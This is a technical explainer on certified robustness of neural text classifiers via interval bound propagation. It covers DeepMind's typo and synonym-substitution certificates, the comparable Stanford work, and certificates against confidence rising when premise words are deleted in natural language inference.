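# DeepMind's certified robustness for text models: symbol substitutions and word deletions

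## What it means to certify a text classifier

Certifying a model's robustness means proving, rather than testing, that it behaves acceptably on every altered version of an input. Researchers developed most certification methods on image classifiers, where the alteration is a small change to each pixel. In 2019 and 2020, a group at DeepMind applied one of those methods, interval bound propagation (IBP), to text. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) certified that a classifier keeps its prediction when someone swaps a few words or characters. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) certified that a model does not become more confident when someone deletes words.

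Pushmeet Kohli led the group, and Johannes Welbl of University College London worked on both papers as an intern. The programme behind them dates from March 2019, when Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) defined a bug, in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. They proposed tackling these bugs through adversarial testing (searching for inputs that break the specification), training models to satisfy the specification, and formal verification (proving that no violation exists). Most earlier work on adversarial inputs had dealt with small changes to images, and the group wanted to try other specifications. In its introduction to an interview with Kohli, 80,000 Hours summarised his view that AI developers should treat robustness as part of the design, just as bridge engineers treat a bridge's ability to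 stay up.

### From words to logits

A text classifier takes in a sentence and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It first replaces each word, or each character in a character-level model, with a list of numbers called an embedding vector. It then joins these vectors end to end and passes them to a neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant (an affine transformation), then applies an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer produces one number per label, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the label with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the probability of the predicted label is the model's confidence.

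Models of this kind fail in two opposite ways. One is over-sensitivity, where the prediction changes although the meaning has not. One classifier that Huang and colleagues trained correctly labelled the review "you 've seen them a million times" as negative, but switched to positive when "seen" became "sern".

A model is under-sensitive when its confidence holds or rises even though much of the relevant input has been removed. Welbl's example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Given the premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy", the model answered "entailment" with 86.4% confidence. Its confidence rose to 91.9% when some of the premise's words were deleted. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*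 (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) had already reported high-confidence predictions on reduced inputs that people could hardly interpret. Test accuracy does not reveal this problem, because a model can score well by relying on spurious cues that survive the deletions.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Researchers usually look for such faults with an attack, a program that searches for the altered input most damaging to the model. If the attack fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed the worst input. HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose promising swaps, missed the "sern" typo and did not change the prediction on that sentence. Huang and colleagues found the typo only by trying every permitted one.

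The same thing happens with images. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tried to make a small network misclassify a handwritten eight. They used 200 steps of a standard gradient search, restarted ten times from random points, and the network still classified the image as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a two. Kohli and colleagues reported that many models that looked robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones.

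Checking every altered input is feasible only for small cases, because each one requires a separate run through the network. The "million times" sentence has 26 letters, and the experiment allowed each letter to be replaced by one neighbouring key. With up to three typos, that gives 26 single changes, 325 pairs and 2,600 triples, or 2,951 altered sentences. For the largest case in the same test set, a collection of film-review sentences, the count is 206 with one typo allowed, 21,116 with two and 1,436,026 with three. Deletions are worse because every word can stay or go, so a passage of n words has about 2ⁿ reduced versions, which is over a million at 20 words and some 280 trillion at 48.

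### Specifications and certificates

A specification is a precise statement of how a model's output must behave over a defined set of inputs. The perturbation space of an input is the set of all altered versions of it that the specification covers. A certificate is a proof that a given model meets the specification for every version in one input's perturbation space.

For word and character swaps, the specification requires that for every input in the perturbation space and every wrong label y,

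logit(y) − logit(true label) ≤ 0.

Verifying this means maximising the left-hand side over all permitted changes to the input. If the maximum is below zero, no permitted change can flip the prediction. An attack gives a lower bound on the maximum, since each input it finds shows that the maximum is at least that large, but a verifier has to compute an upper bound. For deletions, the verifier bounds the probability of the model's original prediction, which must not rise when words are deleted.

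A certificate rules out every attack within a defined perturbation space, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Its value depends on how that space is defined. A certificate that covers up to three typos guarantees nothing about four, and one that covers synonyms from a particular list is less useful if the list is poor. Each certificate also applies to only one input, so certifying one review doesn't certify another.

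Given enough time, complete verification either proves the specification or produces a counterexample, typically by handing the network to a constraint solver. For text, where the perturbation space is finite, checking every perturbed version is also complete. Complete verification can take a long time because proving even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, and no efficient general algorithm is known for such problems. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,311 hours verifying the networks from a single training method on one small-image benchmark, with a cap of 1,000 seconds per input.

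Incomplete verification gains speed by computing an upper bound on the worst violation instead of its exact value. If the bound is below zero, the specification holds. If the bound is above zero, the result is inconclusive because the specification may be false, or the bound may be too loose to show that it is true. A sound incomplete verifier therefore never certifies a false specification, though it may fail to certify a true one.

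### Interval arithmetic, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is among the simplest incomplete methods. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, one layer at a time. For an image, the starting intervals come directly from the permitted change to each pixel. For text, Huang and colleagues first enclose the altered sentences in a geometric shape called a simplex, then compute the intervals.

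Suppose the inputs z to an affine layer Wz + b lie between l and h. Where a weight is positive, the output is largest when the input is largest; where a weight is negative, the output is largest when the input is smallest. So split W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻, with zeros elsewhere, and pair each part with the appropriate end of the interval:

lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻h + b

upper bound = W⁺h + W⁻l + b

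Gowal and colleagues used an equivalent form. If the input interval has midpoint m = (l + h)/2 and radius r = (h − l)/2, the output interval has midpoint Wm + b and radius |W|r, where |W| replaces every weight by its absolute value. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of four. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the output bounds are the function's values at the lower and upper input bounds. The whole computation takes about as much computing as running the network twice, regardless of how many altered inputs the intervals enclose.

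A small example shows what this speed costs. Let x₁ lie in [1, 2] and x₂ in [0, 1], and let one layer compute

u = x₁ − x₂, which lies in [0, 2]

v = x₁ + x₂, which lies in [1, 3].

Both intervals are exact. Suppose the output is v − u. IBP computes the lower bound from the smallest v and the largest u, 1 − 2 = −1, and the upper bound from the largest v and the smallest u, 3 − 0 = 3, which gives the interval [−1, 3]. But v − u = 2x₂, which lies in [0, 2], so the output is never negative, although IBP cannot prove this.

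The value −1 would require v = 1 and u = 2 at the same time, but v = 1 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, and u = 2 only at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0. IBP doesn't rule out this combination because, after the first layer, it tracks separate intervals for u and v and not their shared dependence on x₁.

Gowal and colleagues tightened the bounds on the difference between two labels' logits by merging the subtraction with the last affine layer before applying the bounds. If u and v are those logits, this means simplifying v − u to 2x₂ first, which gives the exact range [0, 2]. In their experiments, merging brought a small but consistent gain. It doesn't help with earlier layers, because the activation functions between layers prevent this simplification.

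### Why depth hurts, and how training helps

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out how fast the looseness in IBP's bounds builds up. They studied networks without activation functions, where the exact output interval is easy to compute. Its radius comes from multiplying all the weight matrices together and then taking absolute values. IBP takes absolute values at every layer before multiplying, so positive and negative contributions that should cancel add up instead. In the example above, x₁ reaches the output through u with weight −1 and through v with weight +1, so its true total weight is 0, but IBP computes 2.

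They call the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius "tightness". It is 1 when IBP is exact and one half in the example. For two layers of random weights with 500 units between them, it is about 0.056. It falls exponentially with depth, and the theorem puts it below 0.0002 at six layers of that width. ReLU networks showed the same exponential decline at the start of training. IBP bounds are therefore close to useless for an untrained or conventionally trained deep network.

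What rescued the method was training the network to suit the verifier. IBP training adds a loss on the worst case that the interval bounds allow. For each training input, take the lower bound of the correct label's logit and the upper bound of every other logit, and compute the usual classification loss on this pessimistic set:

loss = κ · (loss on the actual logits) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case logits)

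Gowal and colleagues started with κ = 1 and no perturbation, then slowly lowered κ and widened the intervals, because the optimisation was otherwise unstable. The added loss favours weights whose contributions do not cancel. Mao and colleagues proved that, for a two-layer network with no activation functions, IBP is exact if and only if all paths from any given input to any given output have the same sign.

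That severely restricts what a network can compute and lowers its accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range. The network trained against attacks had a tightness of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2% on unaltered images. The network trained with IBP had a tightness of 0.803 and an accuracy of 63.0% on the same measure.

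IBP became worth trying on text after a 2018 result on images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues cut the best verified error rate from 19.32% to 8.05% when every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They obtained the 8.05% with a computationally intensive solver. IBP alone gave 8.21% on the same network, so after training the crude bound was nearly as good as the precise one. Researchers had generally assumed that better guarantees would need tighter bounds that took more computation. Kaulen and colleagues report that the leading certified training methods for image networks still rely on IBP in 2026, with only marginal gains since its introduction where the permitted perturbations are larger.

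### Four kinds of accuracy

Both text papers judge a model by several accuracies, and much of their argument rests on the differences between them. The MNIST network just described can illustrate this if its error rates are converted to accuracies by subtracting them from 100. Pixel values vary continuously, so nobody can enumerate them, and the solver's figure takes the place of exhaustive search.

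| Measure | A test input counts if | MNIST network of Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verified accuracy | the model classifies it correctly and IBP proves the specification | 91.79% |
| Exhaustive accuracy | the model passes on every altered version (the papers call this the oracle) | 91.95% |
| Adversarial accuracy | the model classifies it correctly and a particular attack finds no violation | 93.88% |
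| Nominal accuracy | the model classifies the unaltered input correctly | 98.34% |

When the four accuracies are measured on the same test inputs and the same perturbation space, verified ≤ exhaustive ≤ adversarial ≤ nominal. If there is a proof for an input, the model classifies every altered version correctly, so the input also passes the exhaustive check. An input that passes the exhaustive check survives any attack within the perturbation space. An input counts as surviving an attack only if the model also classified the original correctly, so adversarial accuracy can't exceed nominal accuracy.

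The gap between verified and exhaustive accuracy measures how loose the interval bounds are, not how often the model's predictions are wrong. The gap between exhaustive and adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs on which the attack missed a real failure. When exhaustive search requires too much computation, the two gaps can't be measured separately. An input that survives the attack but isn't verified may then be robust, with bounds too loose to prove it, or may have a failure that the attack missed. For the character-level film-review models of Huang and colleagues, exhaustive search becomes impractical at four substitutions.

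## Certifying predictions against swapped words and characters

Huang and colleagues wanted a certificate that takes no more computation as the number of swaps grows. Their specification has one setting, the budget δ, the largest number of words or characters that may change. The true class must keep the highest logit for every sentence within that budget.

The group took synonym pairs for the word-level experiments from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and filtered them by part of speech. In the character-level experiments, each character had one permitted replacement, a neighbouring character on an American keyboard. The specification doesn't cover paraphrases that restructure a sentence.

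### Enclosing the altered sentences

IBP starts from a continuous region, but altered sentences are separate points in embedding space. The obvious region to enclose them is a box, in which each coordinate of each word's vector ranges from the smallest to the largest value among the permitted replacements. But the box does not limit how many words change at once, so it contains sentences in which every word has changed, even if the budget allows fewer changes.

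Huang and colleagues used a simplex instead. Let x₀ be the vector of the original sentence, and let p₁, …, p_M be the vectors of the M sentences that differ from it by one swap. For δ = 1, the region is the convex hull of these M + 1 points, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. For a larger budget, they stretched this shape away from x₀ by a factor of δ, so that its vertices are

v₀ = x₀ and v_m = x₀ + δ(p_m − x₀).

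The number of vertices stays at M + 1 however many substitutions are allowed. The "million times" sentence has 26 single-typo versions, so 27 vertices are enough to enclose all 2,951 versions with up to three typos.

To prove that the simplex contains every permitted sentence, take a sentence s with k swaps at distinct positions, where k ≤ δ. Number the corresponding single-swap sentences 1 to k. The vector of a sentence is its word vectors joined end to end, so each swap changes its own block of coordinates and leaves the others alone. The changes therefore add up:

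s = x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + … + (p_k − x₀).

Each of the vertices v₁, …, v_k gets weight 1/δ, and x₀ gets the remaining weight, 1 − k/δ. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The weight 1/δ cancels the factor δ in each vertex, so the weighted average is exactly s. Therefore s lies in the simplex.

This argument fails for contextual embeddings, where a word's vector depends on the words around it. Swapping one word then changes other blocks too, so the combined change from several swaps is no longer the sum of the changes from each swap alone. Huang and colleagues excluded such embeddings.

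The simplex also contains points that are not sentences, including vertices where one word has moved δ times as far as any real replacement would take it. An invented example shows what this costs. Suppose a sentence has four positions with one-dimensional embeddings, and a unit in the first layer adds them up to get 4. One swap is available at each position, and the four swaps would add 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The unit's largest possible value, and the two upper bounds on it, are:

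| Budget δ | Exact maximum | Simplex | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The exact maximum is the sum of the δ largest changes, while the simplex bound is the largest change multiplied by δ. The box bound is the sum of all four changes, regardless of δ. In this example, the simplex bound is tighter at δ = 2, but the box bound is tighter at δ = 3. In a long sentence with many possible swaps, the box bound adds up far more changes, so the simplex bound stays tighter up to a larger δ. Both regions contain every permitted sentence, so a verifier could compute both bounds for each unit and keep the tighter one. Huang and colleagues used only the simplex.

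### From the simplex to a training loss

The first layer, h₁, is an affine transformation followed by an activation function that never decreases. For each unit i in that layer, the bounds are

lower bound = the smallest value of h₁(v_m)ᵢ over all vertices

upper bound = the largest value of h₁(v_m)ᵢ over all vertices.

Checking the vertices is enough because an affine function of a weighted average of the vertices equals the weighted average of its values at the vertices, which can't exceed the largest of those values. The activation function preserves their order. From the second layer on, the method uses ordinary interval arithmetic.

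A sentence is certified if the true class still has the largest logit in the worst case that the output bounds allow. The training loss is the same weighted sum of ordinary and worst-case loss as for images. Huang and colleagues lowered κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, linearly from 1 to 0.25, so the worst-case loss had three quarters of the weight by the end.

They tested this on two datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has 67,349 training and 1,821 test sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. AG News has 120,000 training and 7,600 test news items in four topic classes.

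The networks were small. For SST, a single convolutional layer applied 100 filters to each run of five consecutive words or characters, followed by a ReLU, average pooling over all positions and one linear layer. The AG News network used runs of ten characters and had two more layers of 100 units. Nominal accuracy was similar to what other groups had published between 2013 and 2018, also with fairly simple models.

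### What the attack missed

The comparison included three other training methods. Normal training used only the original sentences. Data augmentation added a randomly altered version of each sentence. Adversarial training added the altered version that the HotFlip attack selected as most damaging. The last two methods weighted the original and altered sentences equally.

HotFlip, which Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, estimates the effect of a swap without running the model on the altered sentence. It multiplies the gradient of the loss by the change in the embedding vector. This would be accurate if the model were linear between the two vectors, but a swap can change the vector so much that the estimate is wrong.

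All models trained with altered sentences used a budget of three. The table compares the four training methods, with accuracies as percentages.

| Test and measure | Normal | Data augmentation | Adversarial | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters, δ = 3: nominal | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| SST characters, δ = 3: against HotFlip | 36.5 | 37.8 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| SST characters, δ = 3: exhaustive | 10.3 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 73.1 |
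| SST words, δ = 3: nominal | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| SST words, δ = 3: against HotFlip | 71.3 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| SST words, δ = 3: exhaustive | 69.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| AG News characters, δ = 2: nominal | 89.5 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 87.6 |
| AG News characters, δ = 2: against HotFlip | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| AG News characters, δ = 2: exhaustive | 65.1 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |

The SST character results are the paper's central finding. Adversarial training scored highest against HotFlip, at 74.9%, but only 25.8% under exhaustive search. HotFlip therefore missed a damaging combination of typos for almost half the test set, some 890 sentences. The model had learned little beyond resisting the attack it was trained against. IBP training scored 73.1% on both measures, and combinations of three typos could change the model's prediction for only about 20 of the test sentences it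 had classified correctly.

Training for that robustness lowered nominal accuracy by 5.6 points compared with normal training. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely attackers are to introduce typos. A service that only ever sees ordinary text would do better with the normally trained model.

The case for IBP training is much weaker at the word level. It beat adversarial training by 1.9 points on exhaustive accuracy but lost 3.3 points of nominal accuracy. The search space is also much smaller, with at most 49 sentences per test example at δ = 1, 674 at δ = 2 and 5,136 at δ = 3, so it is feasible to try them all at these budgets. HotFlip still missed some failures. Changing "provides" to "gives" turned one positive prediction negative, and changing "fails loudly" to "fails aloud" turned a negative one positive. The second swap is hardly idiomatic English, which shows how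 much a word-level specification depends on its synonym list.

Huang and colleagues attribute the larger gap at the character level to the larger perturbation space. The two SST experiments fit that explanation, but size alone doesn't explain the AG News result. The largest AG News space at δ = 2 has 260,282 sentences, about 50 times the word-level maximum, yet exhaustive search lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by only 3.9 points. News items are longer than review sentences, so one typo probably affects the pooling layer's average less. Topic words may also be more redundant than sentiment words.

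### The real cost of a certificate

IBP verification takes more computation than the two forward passes per example that Huang and colleagues describe. The first-layer formula requires evaluating that layer at every vertex, and the vertices are the original sentence and each sentence made from it by a single swap. The longest SST case takes 206 of these evaluations and the longest AG News case takes 722. In the SST networks, only pooling and one linear layer follow, so the two passes cover the smaller part of the computation.

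The saving in computation is still large. Exhaustive search on that AG News case takes 260,282 passes through the whole network at δ = 2, and that number rises with δ. The number of vertices doesn't depend on δ, but it does grow with the length of the text and the number of permitted replacements. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that there can be tens of thousands of single-swap sentences when the text is long and the alphabet large.

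They also describe the method differently, saying that Huang and colleagues compute the bounds after the pooling layer, while the 2019 paper's formula places them after the first layer. The group released its code with Google DeepMind's software repository *Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, which has a folder for the text experiments, but the documentation doesn't specify where the bounds begin.

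Bounds are much tighter when the verifier computes them after pooling rather than before. Imagine a text with 100 overlapping five-character windows, where any typo raises the output of the five windows containing it by 1. One typo then raises the average by 0.05. If the verifier computes bounds before pooling, it finds the worst typo for each window separately, so every window's upper bound rises by 1 and so does the average. That increase is 20 times too large because it combines worst cases that require a different typo in every window, which removes most of the benefit of having a budget. If each single-typo sentence instead passes through both the convolution and the pooling before the verifier computes bounds, the bound on the average rises by the correct 0.05.

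Computing the bounds after pooling raises a different problem when δ is 2 or more. The vertex rule holds for an affine transformation followed by one activation function, but in the paper's appendix the ReLU comes between the convolution and the average. Suppose two windows each output 1, and two typos each lower a different window by 1. With both typos, the average is 0. At δ = 2, each stretched vertex lowers one window to −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, and leaves the other at 1. The lowest average at any vertex is therefore 0.5, which is not a valid lower bound because the true average can be 0. Averaging before the ReLU would avoid this, since convolution and averaging together are affine. The problem doesn't arise at δ = 1, where the vertices are the actual sentences. The exhaustive accuracies in the table are unaffected because they come from running the model on every altered sentence.

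### Moving synonyms closer together

IBP could verify few sentences for models that had not been trained for it. Huang and colleagues suspected that the embeddings were the cause. Standard word vectors, such as the GloVe vectors they used, reflect which words occur in similar contexts, so a word's synonyms are not always nearby. Distant synonyms make a large simplex, which gives loose bounds.

To test this, they repeated the word-level experiments with counter-fitted embeddings, a technique that Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016. Counter-fitting adjusts existing vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The number of examples that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for the normally trained model at δ = 1. Exhaustive accuracy also improved, so the models themselves had become more robust, but nominal accuracy fell slightly.

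The test somewhat favours the technique, because PPDB supplied both the permitted swaps and many of the word pairs used for counter-fitting. The embeddings had therefore been adjusted to suit the specification being tested. The gain might be smaller with a different synonym list.

### Boxes around every word

A Stanford group posted its own method for certifying text models with IBP in September 2019, the same month the DeepMind paper went online. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed any number of words in a text to change at once, provided each replacement came from that word's list. Each list held up to eight near neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space, and at test time a language model removed replacements that made the text implausible.

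When there is no limit on the number of swaps, a box is the natural region, and it needs no single-swap sentences. In the four-position example, its bound of 5.0 is exact when all four words can change. The perturbation spaces are much larger than DeepMind's. The median film review in the IMDB dataset has 10³¹ altered versions, so exhaustive search is infeasible.

Jia and colleagues found that giving interchangeable words the same vector, a simpler way to seek robustness, destroys too much information. A word's substitutes have substitutes of their own, and grouping all the words linked in this way put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

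They instead added a trainable layer that transforms each word vector before the verifier computes the boxes. Training can then arrange the vectors so that each word's replacements fit into a small box. Without this layer, their convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% verified accuracy on the IMDB development data. Both groups found that the arrangement of the word vectors largely determines how much IBP can prove.

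Jia and colleagues measured verified accuracy and accuracy against a genetic attack, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate texts. True robustness lies between these two accuracies. They tested 1,000 IMDB reviews and the full test set of SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. On SNLI, only the hypothesis could change. The IMDB figures below are for the convolutional network, and the SNLI figures are for a simpler model that adds up the word vectors.

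| Training | IMDB: attack / verified | SNLI: attack / verified |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9 / 0.1 | 40.5 / 2.3 |
| Data augmentation | 35.2 / 0.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 |
| IBP | 75.0 / 74.2 | 75.0 / 72.7 |

For the IBP-trained network on IMDB, the certificates and the genetic attack together leave only eight of 1,000 reviews undecided. Accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Computing certificates for the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

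These results are more impressive than DeepMind's word-level ones because the guarantee covers any number of swaps in texts that can run to hundreds of words. Jia and colleagues at Stanford also derived interval rules for multiplication and softmax, which let them certify recurrent networks and a model with attention, whereas DeepMind certified only convolutional and fully connected layers. But they didn't test typos, and they left out adversarial training as too slow, although it was the strongest competitor in DeepMind's word-level experiment.

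### Which paper came first

Huang and colleagues at DeepMind presented their paper at the EMNLP conference in Hong Kong in November 2019, where the Stanford paper also appeared. The DeepMind group made the broader claim that, to their knowledge, they were the first to introduce verification and verifiable training for neural networks in language processing. The Stanford group claimed the first models provably robust to all substitutions in the family it studied. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call the two papers concurrent, which the dates support.

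Stanford's claim is narrow enough to be compatible with DeepMind's work. DeepMind's broader claim is harder to defend, partly because of the group's own earlier research. Chenglong Wang and colleagues, including Huang, Dvijotham and Kohli, had already published a paper in 2019 on verifying limits on output length for models that generate sequences, such as translation systems. Provable defences for simpler text models date back to at least 2006, when Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis trained linear classifiers to withstand the deletion of input features. DeepMind can fairly claim to share with Stanford the first certified training of neural text classifiers, and to have produced the first such certificates for typos.

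## Certifying that deleting words does not raise confidence

A certificate for swapped words guarantees that the prediction stays the same. Deletions need a different guarantee, because a model should be less confident when most of its input is missing.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* showed that deleting words can make a model much more confident. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to a model's prediction, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Given a passage about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 78% confidence. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence.

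On SNLI, they could cut the average hypothesis to 1.5 words without changing the predicted label. Crowd workers' accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 76.4% with the full hypothesis to 27.7% with the reduced one. A second network, a decomposable attention model, made the same prediction on the reduced hypotheses 81.3% of the time. Welbl and colleagues later set out to verify this architecture.

Deleting words from the premise instead raised the model's confidence in the earlier example of the boy in the blue shirt. For 20% of the SNLI test set, at least 78% of the premise's words could be deleted without lowering the model's confidence. The search behind these figures can miss such deletions, so the problem may be worse.

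### What the specification allows and forbids

Let ŷ be the model's prediction on the full input x. The specification requires that for every reduced input x′,

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x).

The reduced inputs cover every choice of premise words to delete, in premises of up to 48 words.

Welbl and colleagues call this a conservative choice because it only forbids confidence from rising. A stricter rule could require confidence to fall as more words disappear, but it is hard to say by how much, since deleting "the" should change little and deleting "not" can reverse the meaning. Even the weaker rule has exceptions. Deleting "somewhat" from the premise "The room is somewhat dark" makes it more certain that the premise entails the hypothesis "The room is dark", so confidence should rise. The group acknowledges this exception and notes that such words are very rare in its datasets.

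The "neutral" label, which applies to about a third of SNLI pairs, is a more serious exception. A hypothesis is neutral if the premise neither supports it nor rules it out, and a premise with fewer words usually supports and rules out less. A sensible reader would therefore often become more confident in "neutral" as words are deleted from the premise, but the specification forbids a model from doing so.

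In other respects the rule is too lenient. A model that ignores the premise satisfies it on every input, because its confidence never changes. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (Van Buuren, 2026) proposes a stronger requirement, that uncertainty should grow with the amount of missing information. In its experiment, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, answered questions about passages cut to various lengths, with ten answers sampled per question. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 5%, but the most frequent answer still made up 52% of the samples on average. Average confidence had fallen, as a rule against rising confidence would require, but it was still far too high for answers that were mostly wrong.

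Welbl soon moved away from deletions. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) wrote that reduced inputs usually look unnatural to people and that it is unclear how a model should respond to them. They instead altered names in questions so that the passage no longer contained the answer. Google's BERT model answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", its confidence in the same answer rose to 99%. Changing names makes the right behaviour clearer, but the paper relies on search and offers no certificates.

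### The decomposable attention model

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) designed the network in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* around the idea that NLI often needs little more than matching words. Matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "awake" with "cannot sleep" is enough to see that "Bob is awake" follows from a sentence saying that Bob "cannot sleep". The basic model ignores word order. With 382,000 parameters, excluding word vectors, it reached 86.3% accuracy on SNLI, matching the best earlier model, which had 3.4 million.

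The hypothesis has word vectors a₁, …, a_I, and the premise has word vectors b₁, …, b_J. The model has three trained subnetworks, F, G and H, and works in three steps.

**Attend.** The model scores every pair of words, one from each sentence, by e_ij = F(a_i) · F(b_j). For each hypothesis word i, a softmax turns the scores into weights on the premise words:

w_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik).

The weighted average β_i = Σ_j w_ij b_j is the part of the premise that corresponds to hypothesis word i. Similarly, each premise word j receives a weighted average α_j of the hypothesis words.

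In the compare step, the subnetwork G takes each word together with its weighted average and returns a comparison vector. For premise word j, this vector is g_j = G([α_j, b_j]).

**Aggregate.** The model adds up the comparison vectors of each sentence:

v₁ = Σ_i G([a_i, β_i]) and v₂ = Σ_j g_j.

H then computes the three logits from v₁ and v₂.

### Deleting one word

Deleting premise word r leaves the hypothesis intact, so every other premise word keeps its average α_j and its comparison vector g_j. The sum for the premise changes from v₂ to v₂ − g_r.

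The hypothesis words must spread their attention over the remaining premise words. Their scores don't change, but the softmax has one term fewer in its denominator, so each remaining weight grows to

w′_ij = w_ij / (1 − w_ir).

If a hypothesis word has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three premise words, deleting the first premise word rescales the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. This step is exact and needs no intervals. Welbl and colleagues then compute the resulting vectors for each position where a word could be deleted, take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, and pass these intervals through the remaining layers by interval bound propagation (IBP).

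For single deletions, bounds save little computation, since trying them all takes at most 48 runs of the model. Bounds become necessary when any number of words can be deleted.

### Deleting any number of words

The attention weights on the remaining words always sum to 1, so each β_i is still a weighted average of premise word vectors. Each coordinate of β_i therefore lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate among b₁, …, b_J. This bound is simple, but it gives every hypothesis word the same interval and so discards everything the attention step has learned. Jia and colleagues had bounded the same architecture under word substitutions, using a general interval rule for softmax.

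The bound on v₂ depends on the activation function. Welbl and colleagues replaced the original ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation whose output is always positive. Every coordinate of every g_j is then positive, so deleting more words can only make the sum smaller. The sum is smallest when one word remains and largest when only one is missing. For any deletion that leaves at least one word, each coordinate satisfies

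min_r g_r ≤ v₂′ ≤ v₂ − min_r g_r.

An invented premise of three words shows how loose this is. Let the comparison vectors be g₁ = (2, 5), g₂ = (3, 1) and g₃ = (5, 2), so that v₂ = (10, 8). The smallest coordinates are 2 and 1, which gives a lower bound of (2, 1) and an upper bound of (8, 7). There are six possible reductions:

| Words kept | v₂′ | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5) | −3 |
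| 2 | (3, 1) | 2 |
| 3 | (5, 2) | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | (5, 6) | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | (7, 7) | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (8, 3) | 5 |

None of them reaches (2, 1) or (8, 7). Reaching (2, 1) would require keeping only word 1 and only word 2 at the same time. If the next layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the true range is −3 to 5, but interval arithmetic gives −5 to 7. Longer premises make the interval wider, since it runs from a single word's contribution to nearly the whole sum.

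From here, IBP carries the bounds to the logits. The highest possible probability of the predicted label combines that label's upper bound u with the lower bounds l of the others:

exp(u_ŷ) / (exp(u_ŷ) + Σ_{c≠ŷ} exp(l_c)).

If this is no higher than the original confidence, no deletion can raise the confidence, and the input has its certificate.

The interval for v₁ always contains the original v₁, because the original β_i are also weighted averages of the premise words. If the logits depended only on v₁, the upper bound on confidence could never be below the original confidence. A proof that confidence falls must therefore rely on v₂, whose upper bound is below its original value by min_r g_r. With ReLU, that gap would be zero in any coordinate where some word contributes zero.

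### Training the model to pass

The group added a hinge loss to the usual classification loss:

max(0, upper bound on P(y) − P(y | x)),

where y is the correct label. The penalty is zero once IBP proves that no deletion raises the correct label's probability, and otherwise it grows with the size of the possible violation. As in earlier IBP training, the full perturbation space was too much at the start. The group raised the maximum number of deleted words gradually from 1 to 48, and widened the intervals around their midpoints until they reached full size.

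"Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions" compares IBP training with five alternatives, including standard training, which uses only the classification loss. Data augmentation deletes random words and penalises any resulting rise in confidence. Random adversarial training tries 512 randomly shortened versions of the input and uses the one that raises confidence most. Beam-search adversarial training looks for the worst case more systematically, deleting one word at a time and keeping the ten versions that raise confidence most at each step.

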